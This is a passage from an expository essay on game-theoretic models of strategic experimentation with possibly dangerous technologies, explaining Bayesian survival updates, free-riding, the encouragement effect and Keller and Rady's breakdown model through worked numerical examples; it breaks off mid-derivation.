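# Free-riding and the informational assumptions in models of experimenting with dangerous technologies

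## What a survived trial tells an observer

Strategic experimentation is the part of game theory that studies parties who try an option of unknown quality and can learn from one another's attempts. The option may be a new crop, a research project, or a potentially dangerous technology. When a technology might be dangerous, each use without an accident makes it look a little safer, both to the user and to anyone else who sees the result. Because the user carries most of the risk but everyone gains the knowledge, each party has some reason to hold back and let others go first, which economists call free-riding. Whether this leads to too few trials, and by how much, depends a surprising amount on what the parties can see.

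*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) introduces its model with the example of aircraft batteries. Lithium-ion batteries store more energy for their weight than the older nickel–cadmium kind, and Boeing put them in its 787 Dreamliner. After the new batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350. Airbus had learned about its own options from aircraft that Boeing had built and other companies were flying.

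### A safe arm and a risky arm

The underlying decision problem predates the game. Statisticians long fixed the size and composition of their samples before an experiment began. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described an emerging theory in which both can depend on the observations as they come in. The standard example is a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose odds he does not know, so problems of this kind are called bandit problems and each option is called an "arm". Bergemann and Välimäki (2006), in *Bandit Problems*, a survey of the economic applications, describe a trade-off between exploration, trying the arms to find the best, and exploitation, playing the arm that currently looks best.

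A model of a dangerous technology needs only two options, called arms. The safe arm, which may be using the old battery or doing without, has a known payoff. The risky arm is better if the technology is harmless and worse if it is not, and nobody knows which is true. Each use of the risky arm is a trial, which yields a payoff today and information for later. Someone who will face the choice only once should ignore the information, but someone who will face it many times may sensibly try the risky arm even when its expected payoff today is lower than the safe arm's, because she can keep using the technology if it proves harmless and drop it if it does not.

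### The survival update

Let *p* be the observer's belief, the probability that the technology is dangerous given what the observer knows so far. A dangerous technology causes an accident in any one trial with probability λ, the hazard rate, and a safe technology never causes one. An accident is therefore conclusive evidence of danger, so the belief rises to 1 and stays there. A trial without an accident is much weaker evidence, since a dangerous technology also passes with probability 1 − λ.

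How much weaker follows from Bayes' rule. There are two ways to observe *k* trials and no accident. Either the technology is dangerous and was lucky every time, which has probability p₀(1 − λ)^k, where p₀ is the belief at the start, or it is safe, which has probability 1 − p₀. The new belief is the share of the lucky-but-dangerous case in the total:

p_k = p₀(1 − λ)^k / [p₀(1 − λ)^k + 1 − p₀]

*Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) uses exactly this form of the update. If p₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the probability of surviving ten trials of a dangerous technology is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.107 = 0.032 and the denominator is 0.732, so the belief that the technology is dangerous falls from 0.3 to about 0.044.

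Each clean trial multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − λ, here 0.8, however many trials came before it. But the probability of danger falls most in the early trials, by about 0.26 over the first ten and by only 0.04 over the next ten.

Before the trials, an observer cannot expect to be reassured on average. With these numbers, the chance of getting through ten trials without an accident is 0.732, and there is a 0.268 chance of an accident, which raises the belief to 1. The average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.3, the same as before the trials. Trials help distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones, and the people who report growing confidence are those whose trials have so far passed without an accident.

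The speed of the sorting depends on the hazard rate. The table gives the belief after *k* clean trials, always starting from 0.3.

| Clean trials | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.249 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.204 | 0.279 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.133 | 0.260 |

If a dangerous technology fails often, trials reveal the danger quickly. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, an observer needs about 222 trials without an accident to reach the same belief as after ten such trials in the left-hand column. This is a problem because the accidents that people worry about most tend to be rare and large.

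The formula does not depend on who ran the trials. Ten parties with one trial each change the belief as much as one party with ten, provided they all see each other's results. In Keller and Rady's continuous-time model, λ is a rate, and the belief p falls at speed Kλp(1 − p) as long as nothing goes wrong, where K is the total use by all parties. The belief of a party that contributes nothing to K still falls by the same amount.

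### What the update takes for granted

The calculation depends on conditions that are rather hard to meet. It requires a known hazard rate, independent trials, accidents that everyone sees at once, and a danger that does not change over time. It also requires an observer who survives to record the accident, and the largest catastrophes may leave no such observer.

Feynman (1986), in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A run of 25 flights without a loss does little to settle this disagreement, because it has a probability of about 0.78 on the engineers' figure and almost 1 on the managers'. Someone who began by giving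 the two figures equal weight would still put about 44% on the engineers' figure after the 25 flights.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also slows the update. If the starting belief of 0.3 that the technology is dangerous is split equally between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, the probability of danger after ten clean trials is 0.178, about four times the figure in the original example. Nearly nine-tenths of that probability belongs to the slower hazard, because the faster one would probably have caused harm by then.

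Feynman also objected to what people counted as a success. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and the safe return of those flights was taken as evidence of safety. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. His point follows from the formula, at least for a player who knows the gun is loaded, because if p₀ is 1, then p_k is 1 for every *k*. Survival is informative only to someone who thinks the chambers may all be empty. The eroded seals were a reason to think the flights were dangerous, but a count of accidents and non-accidents leaves them out.

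Independence matters because trials run under the same conditions may pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where ten trials always have the same outcome, they count as a single trial and the belief falls only to 0.255. Incomplete reporting also weakens the evidence. If an observer hears of only half of all accidents, a trial with no reported accident is about as informative as it would be with full reporting and a hazard rate of 0.1, and ten such trials lower the belief to 0.13.

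Pitsuwan says he assumes a constant hazard for tractability. He notes that the hazard could rise as errors accumulate or hostile users appear, and could fall as society grows wiser in handling the technology. When the hazard is the same in both periods of his model, either both generations use the technology or neither does, but when it differs, one may use it while the other abstains. The update also depends on the future resembling the past, so if the hazard changes, a clean record from a mild period is weak evidence about a harsher one.

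### Why each party would like the other to go first

Suppose all of these conditions hold. Klein gives the example of two neighbouring farmers who are considering a new crop, each of whom can see what the other plants and what it yields. Each would rather the other tried the crop first, because he could then learn from the harvest without giving up a season of his own.

In a small example, two parties each choose whether to use a technology in each of two periods. A party gains 1 in each period it uses the technology and 0 in each period it doesn't. There is a 0.3 probability that the technology is dangerous, in which case a party that uses it also loses 4 per period. If either party uses it in period 1, both learn whether it is dangerous.

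A party that goes first expects a payoff of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in period 1. In period 2 it knows whether the technology is safe and uses it only if it is, so it expects 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Its total expected payoff is 0.5. A party that waits while the other goes first avoids the expected loss in period 1 and still expects 0.7 in period 2. If both wait, neither learns anything, using the technology in period 2 still has an expected payoff of −0.2, and each gets 0 by not using it.

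| | The other party uses first | The other party waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Use in period 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Wait in period 1** | 0.7 | 0 |

Each party wants a trial enough to run it alone if necessary, but would prefer that the other ran it. *Be My Guinea Pig*, a paper on one-armed bandit games, takes its title from this preference. One party's trial also informs the other, but the party deciding whether to run it does not count that benefit. This is called an informational externality. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) describe information from trials as a public good, which people under-provide because they can benefit from trials that others run. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) call such games purely informational social dilemmas because the players affect each other only through information.

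The assumption that one trial settles whether the technology is dangerous is important here. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 0.2 and an accident causes a loss of 20, so the expected loss from a period of dangerous use is still 4. One clean trial now lowers the belief only from 0.3 to 0.255. At that belief, use in period 2 has an expected value of 1 − 4 × 0.255, which is slightly below zero, so a clean trial would not change anyone's decision. Information has value only if it can change what someone does, so the trial would have an expected loss of 0.2 and no informational benefit. It might well be worth running if there were more periods to come.

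### Cutoffs, the planner and equilibrium

In the version where one trial reveals everything, a single period of use is worth 1 − 4*p* at belief *p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.25. A party that considers only the current period uses the technology when *p* is below this myopic cutoff and abstains when *p* is above it. In general, if use brings a benefit *b* and an accident causes a loss *c*, the myopic cutoff is *b*/(λ*c*).

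A lone party that looks ahead to period 2 adds the value of knowing, 1 − p, to the first-period value, 1 − 4p. The sum is positive below p = 0.4, which is the party's cutoff. The first-period value alone is positive only below p = 0.25. At the example's belief of 0.3, the trial therefore has a negative expected value in the first period, but the information it provides makes it worth running.

Economists then measure efficiency against the choice of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximizes the parties' joint payoff. The planner counts the value of knowing the result once for each party. With two parties, a trial is therefore worthwhile if (1 − 4p) + 2(1 − p) is positive, which means p must be below 0.5. With ten parties, the cutoff is about 0.79. A larger risk is worth taking when more people can use the result, as long as the risk falls on the one who takes it.

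When p is between 0.4 and 0.5, the planner would run the trial but neither party will. At p = 0.45, the party that goes first expects −0.8 + 0.55 = −0.25 and the other expects 0.55, so the trial would leave the pair better off by 0.30. Running fewer trials than the planner would choose is called under-experimentation, and running more is called over-experimentation. Guzman and Ventura, in *A model of experimentation with information externalities*, prove a general result of this kind, in which players stop while further trials would still benefit the group.

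At p = 0.3 the problem is different. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. If one party goes first and the other waits, that is an equilibrium. The planner would order the same thing, since a second simultaneous trial adds nothing, so free-riding does no harm in this case. But there are two such equilibria, each party prefers the one in which it waits, and the game provides no rule for choosing between them.

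If the parties cannot agree on who goes first, they may end up in the symmetric equilibrium, where each goes first with a probability of 5/7. Waiting is then worth 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as going first, so nobody has a reason to change. In about 8% of cases, both wait and the technology goes untried. With ten parties, each goes first with a probability of only 13%, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 25%. The ten parties jointly earn 5.0 in this equilibrium, while the planner could get them 6.8.

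In longer games, a strategy could depend on everything that has happened, including who shirked three years ago. Most of the literature restricts attention to Markov perfect equilibria, in which each party's action depends only on the current belief and the strategies are best replies to one another at every belief. In many of these models, the efficient policy is a cutoff. Under such a policy with bad news, if the initial belief that the technology is dangerous is below the cutoff, each clean trial lowers it further and use continues until an accident. If the belief starts above the cutoff, nobody tries the technology, so the belief never changes, even if the technology is perfectly safe.

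The Markov restriction keeps the mathematics manageable, but it causes some of the inefficiency by ruling out rewards and punishments for past behaviour. Guzman and Ventura show that sufficiently patient players who remember earlier actions can sustain the efficient outcome. The survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) reports that, with bad news, a somewhat weaker requirement than the Markov one allows fully efficient equilibria for a range of parameters. Findings of under-experimentation therefore apply to parties who do not, or cannot, hold each other to account.

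### Where the models part ways

Much of the later disagreement between models goes back to five questions about information and harm.

So far the informative event has been an accident. In other models it is a success that only a good technology can produce, so an uneventful trial makes the technology more likely to be bad. Suppose a good technology yields a visible success with probability 0.2 per trial, a bad one never does, and the initial chance that the technology is bad is again 0.3. After ten trials without a success, that chance rises to about 0.80, whereas in the earlier example it fell to 0.044 after ten trials without an accident. Uneventful trials are therefore a reason to continue when the informative event is an accident, but not when it is a success.

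An observer learns less from an absence of accidents without knowing whether anyone was running trials. If ten trials and no trials are equally likely, whether or not the technology is dangerous, then seeing no accidents lowers the observer's belief that it is dangerous from 0.3 to only 0.19. Hidden use also affects incentives, since a party that secretly stops its trials does not change what the others believe it is doing. Hörner and Skrzypacz mention firms that observe each other's profits but not their techniques, and co-authors who see each other's output but not the hours worked.

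Consumers see what other people buy but have to guess how satisfied those buyers are. An observer can still learn from a user's decision to continue, because a user with bad private experience would probably have stopped. This case, with visible actions and hidden outcomes, is much harder to analyse, and Hörner and Skrzypacz described it as largely unsolved in 2016. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) compare games with public payoffs, where they find a severe free-rider problem, with games in which each player sees only her own payoffs.

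If an accident takes three periods to come to light, the three latest trials are not yet informative. Ten trials that look clean then count as seven, and the belief in the running example is 0.082, almost twice what it would be if all ten counted. If the delay is longer than the whole history of use, a clean record provides no information.

In the two-period example, the technology harmed only its user. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology causes both parties a loss of 4 whenever one of them uses it. The party that goes first still expects 0.5, but the party that waits now expects −1.2 + 0.7 = −0.5. This is a payoff externality, meaning that one party's use affects the other's payoff directly, apart from anything the other learns. Waiting no longer spares a party the risk, so each would rather go first than watch, and would most prefer that the other not use the technology. The joint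 gain from the trial is exactly zero. If the harm to the bystander were any greater, the planner would forbid a trial that each party is willing to run.

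## 1999 to 2010: shared results, good news and the first account of free-riding

In the two-period example, one trial settled the question. Most trials reveal less, and parties can go on running them for years, so each party has to keep deciding whether to run the next trial itself or wait for someone else's result. Bolton and Harris began the study of this longer game in 1999.

In their model, each party divides its time between the safe arm and a risky arm that is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. The payoff of the risky arm follows a Brownian motion, which moves randomly around a steady trend called the drift. The drift is higher if the arm is good, but the parties can't observe it directly because of the noise. Everyone sees what the others do and earn, so all parties hold the same belief about the risky arm at every moment.

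Suppose a good arm earns 2 a year on average and a bad one earns nothing, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. If the arm starts with a 0.3 probability of being bad, a payoff of 5 in the first year lowers that probability to 0.21, and a payoff of −3 raises it to 0.41. A payoff of 1, halfway between the two averages, leaves it unchanged. Evidence arrives continuously in small amounts, and it can be good or bad.

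Trials that parties run at the same time are substitutes. If one party is already using the risky arm, a second party that joins speeds up the answer by less than it would have alone. It gives up no less by joining, so it is inclined to free-ride.

Trials that others might run later have the opposite effect. Suppose the common belief has become so pessimistic that a lone party would stop. A party that continues might have a good year, and since everyone sees its payoffs, the others might start again. Their results would be useful to it because the question is still open, and it would get them sooner than if it had stopped. Bolton and Harris named this the encouragement effect, and the argument was already in the discussion paper that preceded their article. In their equilibrium, some trials continue at beliefs where a lone party would have stopped, though free-riding still keeps the total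 below what a planner would choose.

The Brownian model is hard to solve. Bolton and Harris studied only symmetric equilibria, in which all parties use the same strategy. Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote in 2016 that nobody yet knew whether the model has any asymmetric Markov equilibria.

### Breakthroughs that settle the question

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, replaced the noisy payoff with a much simpler one, in which a good risky arm produces successes at random moments and a bad one never produces any. A single success by anyone proves that the arm is good, and everyone uses it from then on. Their examples include health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, which is either much better than the old one or little better than a placebo, and oil companies that could all drill at an unexplored site.

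A bad arm in this model is worthless but does no damage. A party gives up only the safe payoff while experimenting, so the model fits a doubtful research project better than a dangerous machine. It matters here because it yields exact results about free-riding.

Let *p* be the probability that the arm is bad, and let λ be the rate at which a good arm produces breakthroughs. Keller and colleagues use the probability that the arm is good, so their cutoffs are one minus the ones below. Until a breakthrough arrives or everyone stops experimenting, *p* rises at speed Kλp(1 − p), which is the survival update with the sign reversed.

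Suppose the safe arm yields *s* = 1 a year. A good risky arm succeeds once every five years on average, so λ = 0.2, and each success is worth 10, so the arm yields an average of *g* = 2 a year. The discount rate *r* is 0.1, and *p* starts at 0.3.

The risky arm's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*), so the myopic cutoff is *p* = 0.5. A lone party reaches this cutoff after about 4.2 years without a success. A party that looks ahead experiments for longer.

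At that party's cutoff, a little more use of the risky arm costs exactly as much as it is worth. The cost is the safe payoff less the expected risky payoff, s − (1 − p)g. The benefit is the expected rate of breakthroughs, (1 − p)λ, multiplied by the gain from having one. That gain is g − s a year for ever, with a present value of (g − s)/r. A planner acting for N parties counts the benefit N times. Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the cutoff:

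P_N = (r + Nλ)(g − s) / [(r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs]

With N = 1, this is also the cutoff for a party on its own, which in the example is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. At that belief, a year of trials gives up 0.5 in payoff and has a 5% chance of producing a gain worth 10, so the expected gain is also 0.5.

Keller and colleagues also show that the total use needed to reach a given belief does not depend on how quickly the parties reach it. The table gives this total in trial-years, where one trial-year is one party using the risky arm full-time for a year.

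| | Belief at which trials stop | Trial-years without a breakthrough | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 0.750 | 9.7 | 14% |
| Planner for two | 0.833 | 12.3 | 9% |
| Planner for ten | 0.955 | 19.5 | 2% |

Even the planner sometimes gives up on a good arm, because after enough bad luck another trial is no longer worthwhile. But because ten parties would share the benefit, the planner would run twice as many trials as a lone party. All ten would run them at the same time, so the experimentation would end in just under two years.

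### Effort that dwindles

When the parties decide for themselves, they can't be relied on to all use the risky arm at full intensity until *p* reaches 0.75 and then stop together. Shortly before 0.75, the information from a trial is worth barely more than what a party gives up by running it, even if the party has no other source of information. As in the two-period example, each party would rather run trials if the others have stopped, but not if the others are still running them.

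Keller and colleagues state this as a best-reply rule. A party should use the risky arm only if its expected payoff exceeds the safe payoff by more than the cost of a trial multiplied by how much the others use the risky arm. The condition is therefore harder to meet when the others use it more. In the one symmetric Markov equilibrium, each party splits its time between the two arms over a range of beliefs, using the risky arm just enough to leave the others indifferent. Its effort shrinks as *p* approaches 0.75, a value *p* never quite reaches.

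With the numbers above, total use by all parties is as follows, where 1 means one party working full-time.

| Belief that the arm is bad | One party alone | Two parties | Ten parties | Planner for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 1.70 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

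At a belief of 0.6, ten parties together run about half as many trials as one party would alone. At 0.7, a lone party's belief would rise by about four percentage points a year, but with two parties it rises by a quarter of a point.

The parties are still slightly better off than they would be alone, because each bears only part of the burden. At a belief of 0.6, a lone party can expect a payoff equivalent to 1.083 a year. In the symmetric equilibrium each party can expect 1.092, whether there are two parties or ten, and the planner could give each of ten parties 1.301.

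Trials also end at the lone party's cutoff belief of 0.75 however many parties there are, so there is no encouragement effect. Ten parties therefore run no more trials in total than one would, and they have the same 14% chance of giving up on a good arm.

Keller and colleagues explain why. For the prospect of others' trials to encourage a party, its own trial has to make those later trials more likely, and the later trials have to be of some use to it. Past 0.75, an uneventful trial makes everyone more pessimistic, so only a breakthrough could bring the others back. But a breakthrough also tells the party all it needs to know, and nothing the others do afterwards can add to it. A party at 0.76 is in the same position as a party with no neighbours, and it stops for the same reason. (When the news is bad, uneventful trials draw the others in, so this argument fails.)

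### Taking turns

These trials run slowest in the symmetric equilibrium. Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria in which the parties take turns experimenting, with each party using only one arm at any given belief.

In the two-party example, the most unequal of these has both parties using the risky arm until *p* reaches about 0.564. Party B then carries on alone until 0.591, and party A takes over alone until 0.75. The trials end after about seven years, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium they dwindle but never end. At a belief of 0.6, party A expects 1.083, the same as it could get with no neighbour, and party B expects 1.172. The average of 1.128 is higher than the 1.092 each would get in the symmetric equilibrium, though party A would slightly prefer the symmetric one.

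Keller and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives each party a single cutoff, with A always stopping early and B always stopping late. This is why the parties need a swap like the one at 0.591. A party that anticipates a long free ride has a high expected payoff, and by the best-reply rule a high expected payoff makes it willing to run trials even while the other party does. Over some range of beliefs it would therefore want to use the risky arm whatever its partner did. The partner would respond by pausing its own trials, which would reverse the roles.

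When the parties share the work more evenly, they keep working together at more pessimistic beliefs and reach the same end point sooner. That end point stays at 0.75 as long as the number of swaps is finite, because whoever runs the last trial knows that nobody will follow and so stops where a lone party would.

Keller and colleagues avoid this problem by having no last trial. The parties alternate infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, so each can always expect another turn by its partner. If a party skips its turn, the belief does not move far enough for its partner's turn to begin, and the party loses the information that turn would have produced. This loss punishes skipping without anyone having to keep a record of who did what. With two parties, such an equilibrium can take the belief almost as far as the planner's 0.833, but too slowly, because only one party works at a time.

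Real parties probably could not do anything like this. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, treat these equilibria as an artifact of modelling time as continuous. If parties can change their actions only at regular intervals, however short, there is always a last turn, and when breakthroughs are conclusive, no equilibrium has trials beyond the lone party's cutoff.

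### When one success is not proof

In most fields, one success does not prove that an option is good. A new drug may help a patient who would have recovered anyway, and a mediocre oil field may have one good well. In 2010 Keller and Rady extended the exponential model to this case. In their version a bad arm also produces successes, but less often than a good one, so a success makes it more likely, but not certain, that the arm is good.

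This restores the encouragement effect. If a party keeps experimenting past the lone party's cutoff, it may have a success that brings the others back. Their results remain valuable to it because the arm might still be bad. Both conditions that conclusive breakthroughs had ruled out now hold, and in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one party continues beyond the point where it would have given up alone.

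The encouragement effect is small in a five-party example that Hörner and colleagues work out. The safe arm pays 1 per period, each success is worth 1.5, and the discount rate is 1. The risky arm has one success per period on average if it is good and one every five periods if it is bad. A lone party stops trying it when the probability that it is bad reaches 0.545, and the planner stops at 0.730. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, trials stop at 0.550, which is only about 3% of the way from the lone party's threshold to the planner's.

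One reason is that the party running the extra trial still bears the full burden of it. At a belief of 0.55, a success would cut the probability that the arm is bad to 0.20, low enough for all five parties to use it full-time. The party that ran the trial would gain considerably from this, but a success is unlikely to come soon, and the other four would be just as happy to let someone else run the trial.

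### Free results from outside

So far, all the information has come from the parties themselves, but in practice some usually comes from elsewhere. Diners can consult restaurant guides, and research teams can read patents and journal articles. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) adds a background signal of this kind, a stream of results that arrives whatever the parties do.

They also assume that the parties do not discount the future. Each party wants to minimize its total shortfall, over all time, compared with what it would have earned had it known the truth from the start. The free signal keeps the total finite, because everyone learns the truth eventually. These assumptions lead to a very simple solution. Let *m* be the expected payoff from using the risky arm now, and *f* the expected payoff of someone who is about to be told which arm is better. When *m* is below *s*,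 the incentive to experiment is

I = (f − s) / (s − m)

The quantity I is the value of knowing the answer relative to the cost of a trial. If the background signal is as informative as k₀ parties running trials full-time, each of N parties in the symmetric equilibrium spends a fraction (I − k₀)/(N − 1) of its time on the risky arm. A party runs no trials if the formula gives a negative number, and runs them full-time if it gives more than 1.

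With the same safe and risky payoffs as in the breakthrough example and a belief of 0.6, *m* is 0.8 and *f* is 1.4, so I = 2. Suppose there are four parties and the background signal gives as much information as one party spending a fifth of its time on the risky arm. Each of the four then spends 60% of its time on that arm. If the signal gives as much information as one full-time party, each spends only 33%, and if it gives as much as two, they all stop experimenting.

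The parties therefore free-ride on the background information as they do on each other. In this example, they cut their own trials so much that everyone learns more slowly. Total information at this belief, including the free signal, falls from 2.6 full-time equivalents to 2.33 and then to 2.0 as the free signal increases. The formula implies that, over the range where parties split their time, each unit of free information displaces N/(N − 1) units of their own trials. An outside body that wanted to speed up learning would have to supply enough information to replace all of the parties' trials, and then add more.

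The encouragement effect disappears again in this model, but for a different reason. Parties that do not discount the future do not care when information arrives, so they gain nothing by bringing others' trials forward. The belief at which a party stops does not depend on the number of other parties.

The same formula applies whether the news is good, bad or a mixture. Keller and Rady give the example of an arm with possible payoffs of −10, −5, 5 and 10. Moderate payoffs are more common if the arm is good and extreme ones if it is bad, so a gain of 10 is bad news and may cause the parties to stop. The free-riding in these models does not come from any special feature of breakthroughs, but it could still come from the restriction to Markov strategies, which Keller and Rady keep.

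### Is free-riding inevitable?

Every result above depends on that restriction. Hörner and colleagues ask how much of the inefficiency would remain if the parties could respond to each other's past actions. They let parties change their actions at fixed intervals, allow strategies that depend on the full history, and then make the intervals shorter and shorter.

Their equilibria have two modes. In the normal mode, everyone uses the risky arm until the belief reaches an agreed limit. If anyone holds back, play moves to a punishment mode, in which everyone uses the risky arm only at the most favourable beliefs. A public lottery determines when normal play resumes.

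To see how this could work, suppose a party's belief is just short of the planner's cutoff. If it holds back, the others will stop as well. If it would also prefer to stop once they have, then holding back ends all trials, so it is choosing between everyone's trials and none. Like the planner, it compares what one party gives up by running trials with the information from everyone's trials. It can't gain by free-riding, because the others would no longer be producing information for it to use.

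Good news can make the threat much weaker. If a success makes the arm so attractive that even a lone party would use it, the party that held back can happily carry on by itself. Whether efficiency is possible therefore depends on how much a single piece of good news can raise the belief.

When payoffs have an informative Brownian component, as in Bolton and Harris, the belief moves in tiny steps. Good news is common but changes the belief little, so after one party holds back, the belief almost certainly stays in the region where that party would not continue alone. Hörner and colleagues prove that equilibrium payoffs can then get arbitrarily close to the planner's as the intervals between decisions shrink. The shortfall that Bolton and Harris found therefore comes from the Markov restriction, since the information and the incentives to free-ride are the same.

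When learning comes only from separate successes, the answer depends on their size. In the five-party example, a success at the planner's cutoff of 0.730 would reduce the probability that the arm is bad to 0.351. This is below the 0.545 at which a lone party stops, so punishment can only partly prevent free-riding. The best equilibrium keeps everyone at full effort until the probability reaches 0.601, while a Markov equilibrium stops at 0.550. At 0.550, the best equilibrium achieves 52.5% of the planner's possible gain over the lone party's payoff, and the Markov equilibrium achieves none of it.

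More parties make full efficiency easier to reach, although one might expect free-riding to make it harder. As the group grows, the planner's cutoff moves further from the lone party's, so it takes a more dramatic success to bridge the gap. With the success rates in this example, five parties cannot reach the planner's result however patient they are, but six can if they are patient enough.

When breakthroughs are conclusive, the threat has no force. Once someone succeeds, everybody uses the arm for ever, and nobody can be punished for past behaviour. If nobody succeeds near the stopping point, trials are about to end anyway. So even in the best equilibrium, the parties still stop at the lone party's cutoff and run too few trials, though they avoid the delay by all working at full intensity until then. In the earlier example with ten parties, this would raise each party's expected payoff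 at a belief of 0.6 from 1.092 to about 1.186, compared with 1.301 for the planner.

These results show what parties could achieve, but don't predict what they will do. The equilibria require each party to see at once whether another has held back, and to believe that everyone will then give up trials they would all like to continue. Hörner and colleagues note that subjects in a laboratory test of the exponential model behaved more like the parties in the Markov equilibria, who take turns. But real parties often have other ways to reward or punish one another, and Hörner and colleagues expect these to make cooperation easier. They also suspect that background information would help, because a party that held back could never be sure what would come next. This view of background information is more hopeful than the one that follows from Keller and Rady's Markov equilibrium, and nobody has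 yet proved it.

The proofs do not extend to accidents. Hörner and colleagues assume that any sudden event is good news, and they say that their framework excludes Keller and Rady's later model of breakdowns. They conjecture that the efficient outcome can also be achieved when sudden events are accidents. Suppose the belief that a technology is dangerous is at the planner's cutoff, which is more pessimistic than the lone party's. An accident would raise this belief, and a short period without one would lower it only slightly. In both cases a lone party would still abstain, so the threat to stop all trials would remain credible. The efficiency result for bad news that Hörner and Skrzypacz reported came from a 2015 draft of the same research. In the 2021 version it is only a conjecture, partly because the payoffs in the breakdown model have no closed form unless a single accident is conclusive.

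## 2012 to 2015: learning from breakdowns

A model of breakthroughs suits a drug that may not work or an oil field that may be dry, but a dangerous technology usually looks fine until something goes wrong. In December 2012, Keller and Rady circulated a discussion paper that models this case, with factory machines and household appliances as the examples. The published version, *Breakdowns* (2015), opens with the Dreamliner's batteries instead.

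Each of N parties continuously divides its time between two machines. The safe one costs *s* per period, and the risky one costs nothing to run but may break down. Either all the risky machines are good or all are bad, and *p* is again the probability that they are bad. In the simpler version, a good machine never breaks down, while a bad one in full-time use breaks down at rate λ. Each breakdown costs *h* on average, and the party using the machine bears that cost alone. A bad machine costs more on average than the safe one, so λ*h* is greater than *s*. Every party sees how the others divide their time, and sees every breakdown as it happens.

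The numerical example in Keller and Rady has two parties, with *s* = 2, *h* = 8, λ = 1 and a discount rate *r* of 1. A bad machine therefore costs 8 per period on average, against 2 for the safe one. A cost one period away counts 37% as much as the same cost today, so a period is best thought of as a decade or two. All expected costs below are per-period equivalents, so using the safe machine forever costs 2.

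Hörner and Skrzypacz describe this model as the polar opposite of the one with conclusive breakthroughs, but several of its results are not the reverse of the earlier ones.

### What the planner would do

A party that considers only the present compares the expected loss from breakdowns, λ*hp*, with *s*. Its myopic cutoff is *p* = *s*/(λ*h*), which is 0.25 in the example.

A planner also counts the value of finding out. Suppose all parties use the risky machine until somebody has a breakdown, and then all switch to the safe machine for good. If the machines are good, this costs nothing. If they are bad, the first breakdown arrives at rate Nλ, and discounting reduces its expected cost by a factor of Nλ/(*r* + Nλ). One party pays *h*, and from then on every party pays *s*. The expected cost per party is

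U = p × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + s)

This is 5*p* for a lone party and 4*p* for each of two. The plan is worthwhile if U is less than *s*, which gives the planner's cutoff:

P_N = (r + Nλ)s / [(rh + Ns)λ]

With N = 1, this is also the cutoff for a party on its own, which is 0.40 in the example. With two parties, the planner's cutoff is 0.50.

Most of the value of the risky machine comes from being able to quit. At a belief of 0.30, a party that had to use it forever would have an expected cost of 2.4, which is more than the cost of the safe machine. If two parties use the risky machine and both switch to the safe one after the first breakdown, each has an expected cost of only 1.2.

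The planner's cutoff rises with the number of parties because a bad machine breaks down only once before everyone abandons it, however many parties are using it. A larger group learns sooner whether the machine is bad and, from the planner's point of view, spreads the loss from a single breakdown among more parties. The cutoff is 0.79 for ten parties and approaches 1 as the number of parties grows.

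Breakthroughs and breakdowns also lead to different mistakes. In the breakthrough model, parties sometimes give up on a good arm after a run of bad luck. In the breakdown model, a good arm never gives parties a reason to stop, so they can miss its benefits only by never starting or by starting slowly.

### Where free-riding does no harm

At beliefs below 0.25, a party has no reason to free-ride, because the risky machine is cheaper even for a party that learns nothing from it. Above 0.25, using the risky machine adds an expected cost of *c* = λ*hp* − *s*. The best-reply rule from the breakthrough model still applies, but in terms of costs. A party should use the risky machine full-time only if the party's expected cost is lower than *s* by at least *c* multiplied by the others' total use.

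In the example, if both parties follow the planner's strategy, each expects a cost of 4*p*, so the saving compared with the safe machine is 2 − 4*p*. The other party is using the risky machine full-time, so the rule requires 2 − 4*p* to be at least 8*p* − 2. This holds when *p* is at most 1/3. For any number of parties the limit is

(r + Nλ)s / {[rh + s + (N − 1)λh]λ}

Keller and Rady prove that at or below this belief every Markov perfect equilibrium coincides with the planner's solution, in which all parties use the risky machine full-time until one of them has a breakdown. At beliefs between 0.25 and 0.333, each party still prefers to contribute, even though it takes an extra loss to produce information that the other is also producing, because the loss is small and running two machines settles the question twice as fast as running one.

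### Trials that speed up

Above 0.333 each party would rather leave the trials to the other. The model has one symmetric Markov equilibrium, in which both parties split their time over a range of beliefs. A party will split its time only if it is indifferent between the machines, so the value of the information from a trial must equal its extra cost:

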